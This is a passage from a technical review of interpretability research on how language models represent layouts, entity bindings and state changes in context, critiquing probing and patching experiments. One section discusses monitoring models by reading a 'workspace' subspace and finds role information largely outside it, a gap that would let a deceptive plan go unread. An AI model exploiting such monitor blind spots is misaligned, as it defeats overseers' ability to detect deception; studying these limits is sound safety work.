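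For most of the relations, this shows control over the answer but not over a layout, because Tehenan and colleagues made the edit at the last position before the answer, along directions fitted to sentences that contain the answer words. A vector that only raised the score of "left" would work equally well in a model with no layout. They also report no success rate for random directions or for the unsteered model.

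Other questions would show whether the edit changes a layout the model uses or only pushes the model towards the word "below". After an edit that puts the cup below the table, a model that uses a layout should answer "the table" when asked which object is higher, and "above" when asked where the table is relative to the cup. Pushing the model towards "below" would give neither answer. The experiment asked only for the direction word, so it did not test whether the edit's effect transfers to other questions.

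The sentences are simple English, but the template allows arrangements that people seldom describe, such as a wardrobe above a stapler. These arrangements are useful because the model can't predict the answer from the objects' usual positions.

### A map from a random walk

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, used a task with no relation words. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. The prompt was only the list of words visited by a random walk between neighbours on the grid. The model, Llama-3.1-8B in most experiments, had to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word. It could not have learned from training that "apple" is next to "sand" on this grid, so any map of the grid in its activations must come from the prompt.

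The researchers averaged each word's activations over the last 50 steps and plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation. With enough steps, the plot showed the grid. They got similar results with a ring and a hexagonal lattice. When they put the days of the week in a new order on a ring, the circle of days in their usual order remained in the two main directions, and the new ring appeared in the next two.

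Dirichlet energy measures how well the activations fit the graph. It is the sum of the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words. Dividing it by the same sum over all pairs removes the effect of overall scale:

energy = Σ_neighbours ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ_all pairs ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Low energy means that neighbours on the graph are also close together in the activations. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model learns the structure first and can then make valid predictions. A preliminary causal test gave evidence that editing the activations along the main directions disrupts the model's ability to predict a valid neighbour.

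Arditi (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. Induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, find earlier occurrences of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed them. In a random walk, the word that followed "apple" last time is always one of its neighbours, so a model can take a valid step by copying that word, without any map. When Arditi ablated these heads, performance on the task fell substantially.

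Copying could produce the map as well. Induction heads depend on an earlier head that copies information from the previous token into each token. Take four words on a line, A–B–C–D, with vectors that start out equally far apart:

A = (1, 0, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0, 0), C = (0, 0, 1, 0), D = (0, 0, 0, 1)

Now add to each word the average of the words that come before it in the walk. A always follows B, while B follows A half the time and C half the time, which gives

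A = (1, 1, 0, 0), B = (½, 1, ½, 0), C = (0, ½, 1, ½), D = (0, 0, 1, 1)

The squared distance from A is now 0.5 to B, 2.5 to C and 4 to D, so the vectors follow the order of the line. The energy has fallen from 0.5 to 0.18, although the only operation was copying the previous word.

Park and colleagues rejected copying as an explanation because Llama's accuracy did not rise along the curve expected from perfect memory of the walk. But accuracy would also depart from that curve if a head copied unreliably at first. The ablation is direct evidence that the model depends on induction heads, while the evidence that it depends on the map is preliminary.

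### Using the map for something else

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use such a map for a further task. They call a representation inert if a probe can decode it but the model does not use it. They tested three Gemma 3 models (4 to 27 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 13B on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

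The first experiment changed only where the walk appeared. In one condition, the walk was already written at the start of the model's reply, and the model had to add the next word. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply, several tokens later. The map in the models' activations was about equally good in both conditions, but the models were reliable only in the first. They struggled in the second, and longer walks did not help.

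This fits the explanation based on induction heads. In the first condition, the current token is the last word of the walk, and a head can look up what followed that word earlier in the walk. In the second, the model is processing later tokens, and looking those up in the walk finds nothing useful.

In the second experiment, the prompt followed the walk with examples that paired each word with the word two steps below it on the grid, and the model had to apply this rule to a new word. The walk never moved two steps at once, so copying a neighbouring word from the walk would give the wrong answer. The models did poorly overall. Their best results, on the four-by-four grid, were about 40% for both this rule and a one-step rule.

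Even 40% accuracy is only slightly better than guessing could achieve. For the one-step rule, guessing a random neighbour from the walk would be right 33% of the time. For the two-step rule, the prompt's six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses one more, so picking at random from the remaining three would also be right 33% of the time, without using any information about the grid.

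Some of the models scored above 75% on the four-by-four grid when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, so the examples themselves were not the main obstacle. Activations for the words in the examples also fitted the grid less well than activations for the same words in the walk, so the representation of the grid seems to be weaker in the examples, where the task requires it.

Lepori and colleagues also tested the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, which write out their reasoning at length before answering. With walks of 1,500 steps, some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy dropped sharply on grids. When given the coordinates, both Gemini models were almost always right.

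None of these experiments edited the activations. The conclusion that the map is inert rests on evidence that the map was there and on failures at tasks where it would have helped. A model could also fail because it did not connect the examples with the walk, although adding solved versions of the whole task did not help.

The prompts are very unlike ordinary prose. The main experiments used walks of 100 to 1,600 steps to convey a grid that a few lines could describe. The list of coordinates was closer to how a person would describe a layout, and the models answered much better when given it. But the map that Lepori and colleagues measured came from the walks, and nobody has shown that the same kind of map produces the better answers from coordinates.

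### Worked examples from other grids

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) improved performance on the two-step rule by placing up to 32 demonstrations before the question, each with its own walk, word pairs and answer. Every demonstration assigned fruit names to the grid differently, so the model could not copy the answer from an earlier demonstration. Lepori and colleagues had used only three demonstrations, all with the same assignment.

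Accuracy rose in all three Qwen3 models (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and on all five graphs. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra, with reasoning turned off, exceeded 80% when given 32 demonstrations.

As a control, the researchers shuffled the walk in the question, which destroys the information about neighbours. The Qwen3 models did almost as well, because they had largely learned to eliminate words that the examples had already used. Elimination doesn't fully explain their accuracy, because when they predicted one of the three remaining words, they were right more often than the 33% expected by chance. Shuffling clearly lowered the accuracy of GPT-6.1-Terra and two other commercial models, so those models must have used the order of the walk.

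Demonstrations moved the map into largely different directions of the activation space but did not make it easier to decode. In the middle of Qwen3-4B, a probe ranked a pair of neighbours as closer than a pair of other words 78% of the time without demonstrations and 76% of the time with 16.

The researchers tested whether the model used the map by removing it from the activations of the words in the final walk. They did this at every layer, with 20 rounds of iterative nullspace projection. For comparison, they removed equally large components along random directions. The table gives the average drop in the log probability of the correct answer on the four-by-four grid. A drop of 0.1 means the probability falls by about 10% of its value.

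| Model | Demonstrations | Map removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0.117 | 0.221 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0.129 | 0.124 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 0.023 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

Matsutani and colleagues compared the damage from removing the map with the damage from removing random directions. The difference grew with demonstrations in all 15 combinations of model and graph, and 12 of the increases were statistically significant. They conclude that demonstrations make the model use the map more, though it still uses the map only partly.

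The table supports a weaker conclusion. In Qwen3-4B, removing the map did about as much damage with demonstrations as without them. The damage rose in eight of the 15 combinations and fell in seven. The difference between removing the map and removing random directions grew because the random removals became much less harmful, with damage falling in all 15 combinations. Even with 16 demonstrations, removing the map was worse than removing random directions in only nine of the 15.

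This is a small disruption, but the true dependence could be larger because the ablation was incomplete. After 20 rounds, a new probe in the middle of Qwen3-4B could still rank neighbours as closer about 70% of the time. The study did not test whether an edit that moved a word to another square would change the answer to match. Such an edit would be equivalent to flipping a disc in Othello, and easy to score because the rule determines the new answer.

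The same kind of demonstration also improved accuracy on abstract visual puzzles, web navigation and Othello. These tasks are closer to practical use, but the researchers did not intervene on the activations during them.

### Planning with renamed actions

A prompt can introduce rules as well as positions. In BlocksWorld, a standard planning puzzle, a model has to rearrange stacks of blocks with four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. Mystery BlocksWorld keeps the rules but replaces the names, so "pick up" becomes "attack" and "on" becomes "craves". The model then has to work out from the rules what "attack" does.

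Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied how QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, does this. The model solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles but only about a third of those with this renaming. With other sets of words, accuracy ranged from 5% for gardening words to 48% for a set that included "whisper" and "banish". Accuracy reached 65% with random strings, apparently because the model recognised the puzzle.

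As QwQ reasoned, its activations for "attack" became more like those for the words that meant "pick up" under other renamings. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. These activations represent what an action does, not where the blocks are. QwQ's base model showed much the same convergence when given QwQ's reasoning, so the pattern does not by itself explain why QwQ solves more puzzles.

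For the causal test, the researchers collected vectors for each action and each relation between blocks from later stages of successful reasoning. They mixed these into the activations for the matching words early in the reasoning on new puzzles:

h → ⅔h + ⅓v, rescaled to the original length of h

Some of the vectors came from the same renaming, and others were averages over all of them. With the best of four layers chosen for each renaming, the averaged vectors raised accuracy from 33% to 44% on the "attack" version and from 5% to 10% on the gardening version, but choosing the layer this way inflates the gains. At a fixed layer, three settings showed statistically significant gains, which averaged 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points over 14 renamings, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04. None would remain significant after a standard correction for even four tests.

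The results of the controls were also mixed. Random vectors at layer 20 slightly lowered accuracy, so a disturbance alone is not enough to raise it there. In the earliest layers, however, random vectors raised accuracy, perhaps because they weakened the misleading everyday meanings of the words. In a smaller test, Kharlapenko and colleagues shuffled the vectors, for example giving "pick up" the vector for "stack". This lowered accuracy in the middle layers, as expected if the vectors carry the meanings of the actions. From layer 30 on, the shuffled vectors helped about as much as the correct ones from the same renaming, so gains in those layers may have little to do with what each action means.

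Two further tests compared correct and shuffled vectors directly. Replacing the activations for the renamed words with averaged vectors worked better when each word got the vector for its own action. Subtracting the correct vectors lowered performance by 2.9 percentage points more than subtracting shuffled ones, with a standard error of about 1 point. This fairly specific disruption is better evidence that the model uses the refined meanings than the small average gain from steering.

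The experiments measure whether the model solves the puzzle, so they can't show that an edit controls a particular action. Showing that would require an edit that makes the model treat "attack" as "put down" and write a plan that is correct under the swapped meaning. The prompts are lists of formal rules written in complete sentences, and the model typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens before it solved a puzzle. A reader of ordinary prose seldom has to learn a new meaning for a familiar verb from its preconditions and effects.

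## Which entity has which property

Many texts describe a situation without giving a layout. For example, "The apple is in Box 1, the pear is in Box 2" specifies what each box holds but not where the boxes are. To continue "Box 1 contains the" with "apple", a language model needs binding, a record of which entity goes with which attribute in the current text. Here the boxes are the entities and the fruits are their attributes.

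A record of which words occurred is not enough to tell which box holds which fruit. "The apple is in Box 1, the pear is in Box 2" and "The pear is in Box 1, the apple is in Box 2" use the same words but describe different situations. A model may also have learned in training to associate apples with pies and orchards, but that doesn't determine which box holds the apple in a particular prompt. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) therefore looked for bindings in the activations rather than the weights.

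### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt's hypothesis is that the model attaches an abstract tag to each pair, which they call a binding ID. "Apple" and "Box 1" get one tag, and "pear" and "Box 2" get another. The model answers a question about a box by finding the fruit with the matching tag. In the simplest version, the tag is a vector that the model adds to the rest of the activation:

activation at "apple" = f(apple) + b₁
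activation at "pear" = f(pear) + b₂

Researchers can't observe b₁ or b₂ directly, but they can estimate the difference between them by averaging the second attribute's activations over many texts and subtracting the average for the first attribute. The parts that depend on particular words largely cancel. Feng and Steinhardt did this with 500 samples.

For example, suppose an activation has three entries, where the first two identify the fruit and the third holds the tag. "Apple" is (1, 0, 1), "pear" is (0, 1, 2), and Box 1 has tag 1. Adding (0, 0, 1) to "apple" and subtracting it from "pear" gives (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). Each activation still identifies the same fruit, but now the pear's tag matches Box 1 instead of the apple's.

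Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30B with texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They asked which city each person lives in, and exchanged the tags of the two countries, the two people, or both:

| Tags exchanged | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
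| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The score compares only the two people's cities, after correcting for the model's general preference for one of them. Guessing would therefore give 50%, and a score near zero means the model preferred the other person's city. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or more. The last row is the hardest to explain as damage from the edits, because two harmful edits should do more harm than one, whereas two swaps of matching tags should cancel out.

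This intervention controls the answer, at least between two options. There is also some evidence that the effect transfers to a harder task, in which the question added facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asked for a person's favourite colour. LLaMA-65B was right 73% of the time for the first person and 79% for the second. Exchanging one set of tags lowered these accuracies to between 24% and 28%, and exchanging both restored them to 71% and 77%. The edit involved no colours, so the model must have used the altered binding in a further inference.

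The tags also work across tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33%). Adding tags estimated from sentences about favourite foods then raised accuracy to 80%, and tags from sentences about coloured shapes raised it to 71%, compared with 88% for tags from the original task. Adding random vectors instead left it at 31%.

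Multiple-choice questions were an exception. Feng and Steinhardt gave a fine-tuned model with 13 billion parameters the options "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They replaced the activations only at the end of the word "Negative" and at the whitespace after it, using activations from a prompt with the letters exchanged. This almost completely reversed the model's choice of letter. The word and its tag were the same in both prompts, so the model had stored the letter itself at those tokens.

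### Order identifiers

The tags could number the pairs in order of appearance. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) called these numbers ordering IDs and tested the idea with lists of seven boxes. They recorded Llama-2 7B's activations at the box's label in the question and found that, in the middle layers, their main direction of variation followed the box's place in the list.

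They then pushed the label of the first box along this direction in equal steps. In one example, the boxes contained, in order, coffee, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat, and the question was about the first box. As the number of steps rose from one to six, the model answered "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". It gave "map" twice and skipped "coat". Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the list occupies a range of values along the direction, so a step can stay within one range or skip the next.

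The direction tracks the order of the boxes, not how many tokens come before them. An opening phrase such as "I will find out that" moves every box further into the text without changing the order, and the length of such phrases had almost no correlation with the position along the direction. Feng and Steinhardt had also found that swapping the positions the attention heads use for the two people hardly changed the answers, presumably because the activations already contained the tags.

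But the order identifiers hardly depend on whether the text binds one entity to another. Dai and colleagues wrote texts in which the objects and boxes are "scattered around", so that no object is in any box. The identifiers of the first object and the first box still corresponded almost as closely as before. Dai and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly encodes order, not the relation between object and box.

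### Fetching the answer

Attention heads have to carry this information from the description to the end of the question. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the route in Llama-7B and found a circuit of 72 heads in four groups. With the prompt "The apple is in Box 1, the pear is in Box 2. Box 1 contains the", it would work like this:

1. At the "1" in the description, heads collect information about that clause.
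2. At the "1" in the question, heads look back to the earlier "1" and pick up the position of the right fruit.
3. At the final "the", heads receive that position.
4. Also at "the", heads in later layers use the position to attend to "apple", and copy the word into the output.

Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average. On questions about seven boxes, the circuit still got 66% right, the same as the full model, while random sets of the same number of heads got almost none right. Guessing would give 14%. They left the MLPs in place, so the result is about how information moves between tokens, not how the model transforms it.

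Prakash and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on arithmetic. The fine-tuned model got 82% right, and 72% using only the same 72 heads. When they copied the output of its answer-copying heads into the original Llama, the original did as well as the fine-tuned model. Training on arithmetic had apparently strengthened a mechanism Llama already had.

### Looking back for a character's belief

The circuit fetches the answer only when the question requires it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found the same pattern, which they call a lookback, in larger models that answer questions about what a character believes. The model copies a piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token, where an attention head matches it to the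 address and brings the information forward.

In the main stories, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, Llama-3-70B uses two lookbacks. It first uses the order identifiers of Carla and her container to retrieve the drink's order identifier, "second". It then uses that identifier as a pointer to retrieve the word "coffee".

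The researchers tested the second lookback by patching the activation at the question's final token, a colon. The new activation came from a story with different drinks and the characters in the opposite order, where the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. If the colon already held the answer, the patch should make the model output "tea". If it held only a pointer to the first drink, the model should retrieve the first drink in the original story and output "beer", which was not the right answer in either run. Patching any layer from 34 to 52 produced "beer", and patching after layer 56 produced "tea", so the model replaces the pointer with the word itself between layers 52 and 56.

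The answer "beer" is persuasive evidence because merely pushing the model towards the other run's answer could not produce it. Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so the account covers only the model's successes. The same paper also tests stories with an added sentence saying that one character can see the other. Patching the activations of that sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink the character would have seen.

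### One patch and its possible outcomes

A pointer could identify the right clause in several ways, and a longer list can separate them. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed such a test, which they illustrate with people and their favourite foods and drinks. With boxes, the original prompt would be:

"The apple is in Box 1, the pear is in Box 2, the plum is in Box 3, the fig is in Box 4. Box 4 contains the"

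The right answer is "fig". The second prompt, which supplies the patch, would be:

"The apple is in Box 2, the plum is in Box 1, the pear is in Box 3, the fig is in Box 4. Box 1 contains the"

Here the right answer is "plum". As the model processes the second prompt, these are the tokens that matter:

- At "plum", it can record that this is the second fruit. It has not yet read which box the plum is in.
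- At the "1" that follows, it can combine the box's label with the plum and its place in the list.
- At the "1" in the question, it can look back to the earlier "1" and fetch what it stored there.
- At the final "the", it receives whatever it will use to select a fruit.

The experimenter saves the activation at the final "the" and puts it in the same place in the original run. The model's answer then depends on what the activation held:

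| Hypothesis | Content of the saved activation | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | Pear |
| Lexical | Box 1 | Apple |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "plum" | Plum |
| No binding information | Nothing relevant | Fig |

The model could say "plum" because the patched activation held either a pointer to the plum or the finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguished the two by patching from a prompt with a word that was missing from the original, such as "kiwi" in place of "plum". A pointer to "kiwi" would match nothing in the original list, but a finished answer would still make the model say "kiwi". Gemma 2 2B did not name the missing word when the patch was applied just before the layers that retrieve the answer, but it did when the patch was applied one layer later. So the model had a pointer first and the answer afterwards.

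### A mixture of mechanisms

All three mechanisms affected the models' answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of entity groups, and tested two of them on ten tasks. With 20 groups in Gemma 2 2B, position almost entirely determined the answer at the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the middle answers that no mechanism predicted exactly came from groups near the right position, so the model seems to represent position less precisely there.

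Which other mechanism compensates depends on the order of words within a clause. When the answer came last in its clause, the model mainly used the lexical mechanism, which looks for the entity named in the question; when it came first, the model mainly used the reflexive mechanism, which points directly to the answer. Attention only runs backwards, so in "the apple is in Box 1" the model can't store the box's label at "apple". A search for the fruit labelled "Box 1" would find nothing, so the model needs a direct pointer to "apple".

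To describe the mixture, Gur-Arieh and colleagues predicted the score of the answer in group i as a sum of three terms:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the weights for the lexical and reflexive terms can vary with the group. N is a bell curve centred on p whose width σ also varies along the list. A group next to p gets 14% as much from this term as p does when σ = 0.5, but 88% when σ = 2, where the model can easily confuse the two.

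The formula matched the model's probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that put all the probability on the group at position p scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every group equal probability. This comparison somewhat overstates the formula's advantage, because the measure heavily penalises false certainty. A version that still used only position but spread the probability around p scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which word the question asked for. The formula predicts probabilities averaged over 150 patched prompts, not the answer to each prompt.

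The pattern persisted when unrelated sentences were added between the groups, but the balance between mechanisms changed as the text grew. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism had weakened, and positional information had nearly vanished for every group in the first half of the list except the first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may be why language models often overlook information in the middle of a long text.

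### Several properties at once

In the lists so far, a fruit's only property was its box. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studied texts in which each entity has several properties, such as "The apple is in Box 1 and comes from Spain. The pear is in Box 2 and comes from Chile." Here the fruits are the entities, and each property needs two numbers, one for the fruit and one for the relation. "Spain" is (1, 2) because it belongs to the first fruit and the second relation, and "Chile" is (2, 2).

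In Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B, a linear readout of attribute words recovered both numbers almost perfectly. Projected onto the readout's two main directions, the activations formed a rough grid with one cell for each pair of numbers. Moving an attribute's activation across this grid changed the attribute's score as an answer, which was highest in its own cell. Shifting the relation number in the question lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the attribute in the next cell, as predicted. Disturbing the grid reduced accuracy sharply, while disturbing a random subspace had little or no effect.

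The relation number is more than a count of words. A readout fitted to the original order of properties still recovered the numbers with an R² of about 0.8 when the text listed a later entity's properties in a different order, as in "The pear comes from Chile and is in Box 2". Attributes in similar relations, such as two jobs that a person dislikes, also lay closer together. All the causal tests used synthetic texts, some of which GPT-4o mini had rewritten as more natural stories.

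### Facts that the answer ignores

A binding can also be decodable even when the model's answers don't reflect it. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built probes that identify the words in a text and use a binding subspace to combine them into statements such as "the apple is in Box 1". They report that these statements matched the text in settings where the model's answers did not, including cases of gender bias.

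In one of Dai and colleagues' test cases, a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. The grid linked "female" to the right person in 95% of texts that fit gender stereotypes and 94% of texts that contradicted them, more often than the earlier method did. This test measured decoding, so it does not show what the model does with the link.

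If a probe decodes that the CEO is a woman and the model answers that the CEO is a man, the binding did not decide the answer, though it may still have influenced it. Suppose the binding adds 2 to the score for "woman" and the stereotype adds 3 to the score for "man". The model answers "man" by a margin of 1, and removing the binding would widen the margin to 3. If the model did not use the binding, removing it would not change the margin. Only intervening on the binding when the model gives the biased answer could distinguish these cases.

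### Who treated whom

"The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" contain the same words, so telling them apart also requires binding each person to a role. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) looked for these bindings in the workspace, a small part of the residual stream whose contents researchers can translate into words. Some have proposed monitoring models by reading the workspace. If it contains only concepts, without their bindings, such a monitor could not distinguish a model that plans to deceive its user from a user who plans to deceive the model.

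In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, a linear probe identified the roles from the whole residual stream with 97.5% to 98.9% accuracy. Its accuracy was 57% to 59% from the workspace alone, slightly lower than from a random subspace of the same size. The roles therefore seem to be almost entirely in the part of the stream that the monitor would not read.

Despite its high accuracy, the probe may have learned something specific to each pair of words rather than a general representation of roles. When Dawlah and colleagues trained it on pairs such as doctor and nurse and tested it on driver and passenger, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to about 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

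Steering along a role direction changed whom two of the three models named as the person who acted. But it altered the difference between the two sentences no more than steering along a direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence. The edits may have been too weak, because a separate check that used the same method to try to turn one person into another failed in all three models.

Removing the ten most active workspace directions at the person's name lowered role accuracy in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B from 99% to 74%. The model could still recall which person matched a description, and removing random directions did almost no damage specific to roles. The workspace therefore matters for roles in that model, even though a probe can hardly read them there. The other two models showed no clear role-specific damage. None of these edits targeted the role information that the probe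 found outside the workspace, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models use it.

### Pointers and the described world

Controlling a pointer is not the same as controlling a representation of the world. Compare three texts:

- A: "The apple is in Box 1, the pear is in Box 2."
- B: "The pear is in Box 2, the apple is in Box 1."
- C: "The pear is in Box 1, the apple is in Box 2."

Texts A and B describe the same situation, but the order identifier of Box 1 is "first" in A and "second" in B. The identifier of Box 1 is "first" in both A and C, even though these texts describe different situations. A world representation should vary with the contents of the box, but the identifier alone doesn't. The match between identifiers does, since the apple's identifier matches Box 1's in A and B and Box 2's in C.

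Matching identifiers alone don't show that the apple is in the box, because identifiers also matched in texts where the objects and boxes were merely scattered around. The model must record elsewhere that the apple is in the box and not just mentioned alongside it. The relation number in the cell-based account could be part of that record, but nobody has tested whether it distinguishes the two cases.

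The location of the edit also matters. Feng and Steinhardt swapped tags in the description, before the question. Such an edit should change the answers to both "What is in Box 1?" and "Where is the apple?" They came close to testing this with texts about people, their countries and their hobbies, in which the question could ask for any of the three. Swapping one set of tags lowered accuracy from 100% to 3% or less in every combination they tried, but they made a separate edit for each kind of question.

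The patches at the end of the question, by contrast, change only one lookup. When a patched colon made the model say "beer", the activations for the story stayed the same, so a new question about the story would presumably have got the original answer. These patches are good evidence about how a model retrieves information from its record of a text, but Feng and Steinhardt's exchanges are better evidence that the record itself can be changed to represent a different situation.

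That record may be just a set of labelled clauses that the model searches to answer a question. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that probes at the final token found no consistent record of what all the boxes contain, as expected if the model fetches only the binding it needs. Searching the clauses works well for the box texts described here because the boxes' contents never change after the opening description, so the clause that first mentions a fruit always gives the right box.

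## How models follow changes of state

If a text moves a fruit to another box, the clause that first mentions the fruit becomes misleading:

"The apple is in Box 1, the pear is in Box 2. Move the apple from Box 1 to Box 2. Box 2 contains the"

The second sentence describes a state change, an event that alters an earlier binding. State tracking means taking such events into account, here by naming both fruits.

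A model could keep an up-to-date record. After the second sentence, its activations would represent Box 1 as empty and Box 2 as holding both fruits, and a question would only have to read the record. This is incremental tracking. In query-time tracking, the model keeps no such record. When the question arrives, it gathers the statements that matter, which are the clause that puts the pear in Box 2 and the sentence that moves the apple there. Both strategies give the right answer, but they predict different experimental results:

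| Experiment | Incremental tracking | Query-time tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Probing before the question | The probe recovers the current contents of every box | The probe recovers only what individual sentences state |
| Probing after a question about Box 2 | The contents of every box are still decodable | Only the contents of Box 2 are decodable |
| Patching in activations from another text, just after the last event | Answers about every box change to match the other text | Most answers still follow the original text |

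### What models can follow

In the usual test, a model reads a description of seven boxes and then up to twelve operations that change their contents. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) separately scores the boxes that no operation affects, because a model can get those right by copying the initial description.

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short stories in which objects move between locations. It tested whether a model gave the right final location a higher probability than a wrong one. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. People who read the stories under a time limit chose the right location 79.3% of the time, and a Pythia model with 410 million parameters did about as well. Two models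 with about 70 billion parameters were almost always right, even with four objects and four locations. Made-up words and implausible objects made little difference.

Earlier studies using boxes found the ability to follow changes of state only in much larger models trained on a lot of code. The stories may be easier because the question is where an object ends up, and the last sentence that places the object often gives the answer. High accuracy therefore shows that a model can follow changes but not which strategy it uses.

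### Two empty beakers

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) ran the first causal test in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They used BART and T5, which have an encoder that reads the whole input and a decoder that writes the output. Each text first stated the contents of several beakers, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix. The researchers fine-tuned the models to write the next instruction.

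A linear probe on the representations of the words that first described a beaker recovered its final contents 75.0% of the time in BART and 75.5% in T5. Guessing that no beaker had changed would be right 62.7% of the time, so if the BART probe was right about every unchanged beaker, it was right about only a third of the changed ones. The BART probe got every beaker in a text right only 7.6% of the time, and the T5 probe 14.3%. Pretraining contributed more than fine-tuning. The T5 probe reached 74.1% without any fine-tuning, compared with 64.9% for a probe on a network with random weights.

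For the intervention, the researchers wrote two texts about the same beakers. One ended with the first beaker being emptied, and the other with the second. They encoded both texts, then replaced the first text's activations for the description of the second beaker with those from the second text. The combined encoding implied that both beakers were empty, which neither text described. A model that uses the encoded state should then write instructions that don't need liquid from either beaker.

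The table gives the share of generated instructions that would be possible in each situation, with BART's figure before T5's:

| Encoding given to the decoder | First beaker empty | Second beaker empty | Both empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First beaker drained | 96.2% / 93.0% | 21.6% / 40.8% | 20.4% / 37.9% |
| Second beaker drained | 24.1% / 37.9% | 87.7% / 87.2% | 16.1% / 29.1% |
| Combined | 86.7% / 86.8% | 64.8% / 84.5% | 57.7% / 75.4% |

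The combined encoding roughly doubled the share of T5's instructions that were consistent with both beakers being empty, and nearly tripled BART's. This comes close to control, because the researchers chose a state and most of the output was consistent with it. The combined encoding did not include the instruction to drain the second beaker, so the decoder must have got the information that it was empty from the encoded words that originally described it as full.

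The researchers used synthetic text for this experiment so that they could score the output automatically, and they also fine-tuned the models on such text. They always drained the beaker completely, so a model that avoids any beaker it has just read about draining would give the same results without representing emptiness. Draining only half of a beaker would separate the two explanations, because a half-full beaker can still be poured.

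Toshniwal (2022), in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, found much weaker evidence that BART uses the state when nobody edits it. He fine-tuned BART in the same way and built 100 test cases, each with a known set of possible next instructions. The instruction BART rated most likely was possible in 48% of cases, compared with about 46% for an instruction picked at random. When he also trained BART to write out the state of the beakers, its score rose to at least 70%.

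Toshniwal concludes that even if the ordinary model represents the state, it has probably not learned to use that representation when predicting the next instruction. But a probe rarely recovers the complete state of the beakers, so BART may also have failed because it represented the state poorly. Toshniwal's test required choosing among many candidate instructions, whereas Li, Nye and Andreas tested whether the model would avoid a beaker that had just been emptied. A model could pass the second test without tracking volumes and colours well.

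### Looking for the whole state

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues looked for an updated state in newer models. They mainly tested CodeLlama-13B and repeated most tests on Llama-3.1-70B. Each text described seven boxes, then up to twelve operations that added, removed or moved objects, and ended with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the".

They trained three sets of linear probes on the activations at the final "the", with one probe in each set for each of 100 possible objects:

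- Global probes predicted which of the seven boxes held the object, if any. Their accuracy on objects mentioned in the text stayed below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 for guessing.
- Local probes predicted whether the object was in the box that the question named. Their accuracy was close to 0.9.
- Mention probes predicted whether the text had mentioned the object at all, and were also highly accurate.

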